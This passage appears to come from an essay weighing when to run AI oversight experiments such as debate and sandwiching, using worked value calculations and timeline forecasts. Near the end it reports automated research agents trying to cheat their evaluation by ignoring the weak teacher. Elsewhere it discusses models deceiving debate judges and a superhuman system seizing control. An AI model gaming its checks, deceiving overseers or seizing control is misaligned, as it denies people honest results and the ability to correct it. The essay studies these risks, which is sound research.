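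AI-assisted code review is also common, but it has developed differently from oversight research. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* quotes an OpenAI researcher, known online as roon, who said that staff had "really no choice but to ask another astra" (GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model) to read what the first one had produced. The creator of Anthropic's programming tool said that automatic reviews check the agents' work there and people step in only for exceptions. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude was leading 26% of its research and development work. Under its definition of "leading", a person supervises and approves the results but doesn't have to understand them.

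Most oversight experiments give a judge one difficult answer and plenty of time. These companies have more output than anyone can read, including output their staff could easily understand. The paper argues that the volume will overwhelm human oversight long before AI produces work that experts can't follow. If so, researchers have mostly practised on the later problem, and the shortage of human attention that Amodei and colleagues described in 2016 reached production first.

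Companies can also still hire experts. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* describes how training for fuzzy tasks relies heavily on expert labels, model ratings, or both. When the model ratings are unreliable, developers often bring experts back to write marking criteria and select data. Sandwiching deliberately keeps experts out of the training, and a company has little reason to do that while it can find people who know the right answers.

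### The investment that debate would need

Michael thought debate would need much more work before it could compete with existing training methods. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, he said models weren't very good at judging or debating, so debate would probably take a lot of people and feedback. He expected it to need "the kind of investment that the RLHF pipelines have", and thought organisations with large budgets might be best placed to provide it.

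He also named two gaps that a better pipeline wouldn't fill by itself. Most experiments had shown that debate made judges more accurate, but the aim is to train a more truthful model. Researchers had also hardly studied what to do when both answers are wrong, a case where training still has to push the model in the right direction.

In 2026, Google DeepMind addressed the first gap by training a model on verdicts reached through debate about mathematics problems. The judge was a small model, so the training needed no human raters, which suggests that debate could be cheaper than Michael expected on problems with clear answers. It is still unclear whether a pipeline with human judges would be worth building for fuzzy tasks, because that experiment and the studies with human judges were all far smaller than he had in mind.

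## Comparing an experiment now with one a year later

Researchers who could run an oversight experiment today could also wait a year and run it with better models. The later result is more likely to apply to the models that will eventually need overseeing, but there will be less time to use it. A rough way to compare the two is:

value = chance that the result holds for later models × months left to use it

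These numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured them. Suppose a result obtained now has a 0.3 chance of holding for later models, and there are 24 months left to use it. Its value is 0.3 × 24 = 7.2. Waiting a year raises the chance to 0.5 but leaves only 12 months, so the value is 0.5 × 12 = 6.0. Waiting would be better only if the later chance were above 7.2 / 12 = 0.6, twice what it is now.

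This comparison covers only the finding. An experiment also produces tools and trained people, which can stay useful when the finding turns out not to hold, as they did in work on human feedback.

### The chance that a testbed expires

A testbed stops being usable once models outperform the experts who provide the final check. If this has a one-in-four chance of happening during the year, the value of waiting falls to 0.75 × 6.0 = 4.5. The later result would then need a 0.8 chance of holding to make up for the delay.

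One in four is a guess, but some evidence supports a figure of about that size. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied 60 tests of language models and called a test saturated when the top five models' scores were too close to tell apart. They found that 29 of the tests were highly saturated, including 42.9% of those less than two years old. If 42.9% of tests saturated within two years, and the same share of the remaining unsaturated tests did so each year, that yearly share would be about 24%.

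The match is partly luck. Many of those tests were well under two years old, so the early rate may be higher. But only 54.5% of tests more than five years old were saturated, so some tests last a long time. Saturation also differs from expiry, since models can have similar scores well below those of experts, or still differ from each other well above them. Tests written by experts seemed to last longer than crowdsourced ones of similar age, which is a more useful finding for anyone building a testbed. Keeping the questions private made no clear difference, though only four of the 60 tests had private questions.

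A testbed can become hard to use before models can complete all its tasks. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that by the end of the year the best model would succeed about half the time at software tasks that take a person 24 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) recounts that by early March the estimated task length for Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours, up from about five for the model released two and a half months earlier. But the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the tests contained too few long tasks.

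METR, the evaluation group that ran those tests and where Cotra now works, has since added harder tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's original results showed that the length of tasks models can complete was doubling every four months. At that rate, models a year from now would handle tasks eight times as long. Waiting would therefore improve the chance that results transfer, but it would make the testbed worse.

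People also tend to underestimate how fast AI progresses. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that he, superforecasters and AI researchers had all expected less progress than occurred. A researcher who puts the chance of expiry at one in four should probably suspect that it is higher.

### How many months are left

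The answer depends even more on the time left than on the chance of expiry. The table uses the same chances of transfer, 0.3 now and 0.5 in a year, and varies only the time left.

| Months left | Run now | Run in a year | Run in a year, with a one-in-four chance of expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 24 | 7.2 | 6.0 | 4.5 |
| 60 | 18.0 | 24.0 | 18.0 |
| 144 | 43.2 | 66.0 | 49.5 |

Informed people could put themselves in any of these rows. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They mean AI that a company would rather have than the best human research team working without AI. Less than three months earlier, the one among them who expected it soonest had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

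The philosopher Toby Ord gives a much wider range in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, with a median date of 2038 for AI that transforms the world and an 80% interval from three years to a hundred. The two forecasts are about somewhat different events, but someone who gave equal weight to the first and last rows would get 23.4 for running the experiment now and about 24.8 for waiting, which is practically a tie.

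Ord thinks people should hedge against this kind of uncertainty, aiming somewhat more work at the early dates than their probability alone would justify. He warns against waiting for the uncertainty to clear up, since it probably won't until it is too late to prepare. He also argues that direct work is worth more now because AI safety is more neglected than it is likely to be later.

The months left also depend on when another team would get the same result. If that would happen in two years anyway, an early result adds only two years of use, however far off transformative AI is. Someone who accepts Ord's median could therefore still use the 24-month row.

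### Ord's earlier advice on timing

Ord (2014) had considered the general question twelve years earlier in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, which covers all work on risks that could destroy humanity's future. He called the main reason to wait "nearsightedness". People working far in advance may choose the wrong risk or the wrong approach to it, do something others would have done anyway, or struggle with a task that later tools would make easy. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done early was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

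He also gave four reasons to start some kinds of work early:

- **Course setting.** Changing direction helps more the sooner it happens. OpenAI's discovery of obfuscated arguments is an example from oversight research, since it gave theorists a new problem to solve.
- **Self-improvement.** Skills acquired early are useful for longer. Learning how to manage raters belongs here.
- **Growth.** People who join early can recruit and train others. Ord guessed that an hour spent building a movement might produce a hundred hours of later work.
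- **Serial depth.** Some work has to happen in order. In a full sandwiching experiment, the experts' grades from one round shape the next, so adding staff can't replace all the missing time. Ord was least sure about this one.

One reader replied that research and growth are hard to separate, because good research also attracts people who want to do research. Talking about research, the reader added, brings in people who like to talk instead. Ord had partly allowed for this by accepting that early research could make a field credible or show which parts of a problem matter, though he valued it mainly for those side effects.

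His advice made sense when he gave it. He cited a survey in which the median expert expected roughly human-level AI around 2040, at least 25 years away. With 300 months to go, a year's delay uses up 4% of the time, so waiting is worthwhile if it raises the chance of transfer from 0.3 to just over 0.31. With 24 months to go, the chance would have to double to 0.6. Nearsightedness is still a problem, but there is much less time to wait for more information.

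### The case for advancing superalignment research now

*Research on Superalignment Should Advance Now* (Kim, Yi and colleagues, 2025) gives other reasons not to delay. It uses "superalignment" to mean aligning AI that is far better than people at everything. If researchers wait until such a system exists, it may turn on people suddenly, in ways they can't foresee. Even if people identify the danger, the system may by then control whatever they would need to stop it.

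Kim and colleagues answer two opposing views. The first is that superalignment is unattainable, because people can't supervise models so much more capable than themselves or stop those models from deceiving them. Kim and colleagues think a moderate gap between supervisor and model can be closed without correct answers, so developers could train a series of slightly stronger models on slightly harder tasks, looking for dangerous behaviour and correcting it at each stage. The second view is that alignment will emerge by itself as models become more intelligent. Kim and colleagues reply that models may learn to deceive, and that larger models do worse on some tasks.

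The first reply depends on the premise about moderate gaps, which has little evidence behind it. Most of that evidence comes from experiments such as weak-to-strong training, where results varied widely between tasks. The largest model in their own training experiments had only seven billion parameters.

In 2023, Bowman wanted to wait for models that could debate hard science questions, which is different from both opposing views. Waiting a year for a better debater is very different from waiting for superintelligence, so the paper is a good argument for having a research programme but gives little guidance on when to run a particular experiment.

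Kim and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo judge debates between itself and the stronger GPT-4o. The judge was right 67.5% of the time when the stronger model was honest, but 60.3% when it was lying. They take this as a sign that AI debaters might mislead people, although all the judges were models. If the same is true of people, experimenters who wait a year and keep the same human judges will be testing a wider gap between the models and the judges. This could make the experiment more realistic or make every method fail.

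### Which future models the result has to hold for

The chance that a result transfers depends on which models it is meant to apply to. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, doubts that methods such as debate and iterated amplification will work on arbitrarily powerful models. He thinks oversight researchers should focus on systems whose general ability is roughly human-level or somewhat higher, even if they are far better than people in some narrower areas. Methods that work in this range could help people control such systems, get useful safety research out of them, and judge when it is reasonable to defer to them.

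The chance of transfer is low this year and will still be low next year for someone aiming at arbitrary superintelligence. Today's models are already fairly close to Greenblatt's target, so for someone who accepts that target the chance may be well above 0.3, and waiting a year can't raise it by much. If the chance now is 0.5, an experiment with 24 months of use has an expected value of 12 months of use. After a year's wait, only 12 months would remain, so the expected value couldn't exceed 12 months even if the result were certain to transfer.

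Some people dispute the target. Another researcher shares Greenblatt's doubts about building up from weak oversight to strong, but thinks that methods for drawing out what a model knows could work on much more capable systems. A critic of debate objects that nobody can say how far developers could push debate before it became dangerous. That is a serious gap in the plan, because "somewhat higher" has no clear upper limit. Experiments on successive models might show a method getting worse, but they can't guarantee a warning before it fails.

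### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation treats a result that doesn't hold as worthless, but such a result could do harm if developers rely on a bad method or researchers abandon a good one. If each month of relying on a wrong result does a quarter as much harm as a month of using a sound one does good, the experiment run now is worth 7.2 − (0.7 × 24 × 0.25) = 3.0. Waiting is worth 4.5, or about 3.4 after allowing for the chance of expiry, so even this modest harm makes waiting the better choice.

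If repeating the experiment after a year exposes the mistake, the harm lasts half as long, and the early experiment is worth 5.1. With a one-in-four chance that the testbed expires before the repeat, the early experiment is worth about 4.6, still more than waiting. The case for running an experiment early is therefore much stronger if someone has committed to repeating it.

Repeating the experiment a year later adds value when the first result doesn't hold and the second one does. If the two chances are independent, the repeat adds 0.7 × 0.375 × 12, or about 3.2, to the value of the first experiment. The choice is often between running one experiment and running two, and whether the second is worth its cost depends on the budget.

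Researchers can also make their results more likely to transfer without waiting. In an appendix to their weak-to-strong paper, Burns and colleagues recommend listing every way an experiment differs from the real problem, testing whether the result survives changes to the setup, and rechecking old findings as people learn more about new models. They also warn against choosing methods for their usefulness today, which is a fair criticism of Cotra's preference for projects that could become products.

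Costs can fall while researchers wait. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that its AI agents' work on weak-to-strong training cost about $18,000 for 800 hours of research, or $22 an hour. In the original example, once the chance of expiry is included, waiting a year gives better value per dollar if the experiment becomes at least 37.5% cheaper.

However, these savings apply mainly to experiments that a computer can score, and the agents tried to cheat. One ignored the weak teacher and told the student to pick the most common answer to a maths problem, because that answer was usually right. Anthropic concluded that the bottleneck is moving from having and testing ideas to designing good evaluations, which people can start doing now.

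### Experiments that gain or lose by waiting

| Type of experiment | Effect of a year's wait | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sandwiching where models are now between overseers and experts | Loses | The testbed may expire |
| Studies of how human judges go wrong | Loses | People change slowly, so the results should last |
| Writing hard questions and testing experts and non-experts on them | Loses | Later experiments need them |
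| Training and managing raters | Loses | The skills are useful for longer |
| Debates about a text hidden from the judge | Roughly even | The gap stays open, but models argue better |
| Improving a method against an automatic score | Gains | AI agents make it cheaper |
| Debates on questions the models can't yet answer | Gains | A failure now would reveal little |
| Tests for deception that only capable models show | Gains | The behaviour may not exist yet |

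Waiting helps most clearly with questions that models can't yet answer. For a debate experiment on GPQA in 2023, the chance that the results would transfer was perhaps 0.05. Even with 24 months to use them, the experiment would be worth only 0.05 × 24 = 1.2, so waiting was right. Tests for deception are similar, but researchers need them early because nobody knows in advance which model will be the first to show deception.

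Tasks that call for judgement are harder to place. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Experts can therefore still check the answers, and Greenblatt names philosophy and strategy among the subjects where he most wants better oversight. But models may not have passed the lower threshold, since an ordinary careful reader might judge a philosophical argument as well as they do. Researchers could test this now by giving the same arguments to non-philosophers.
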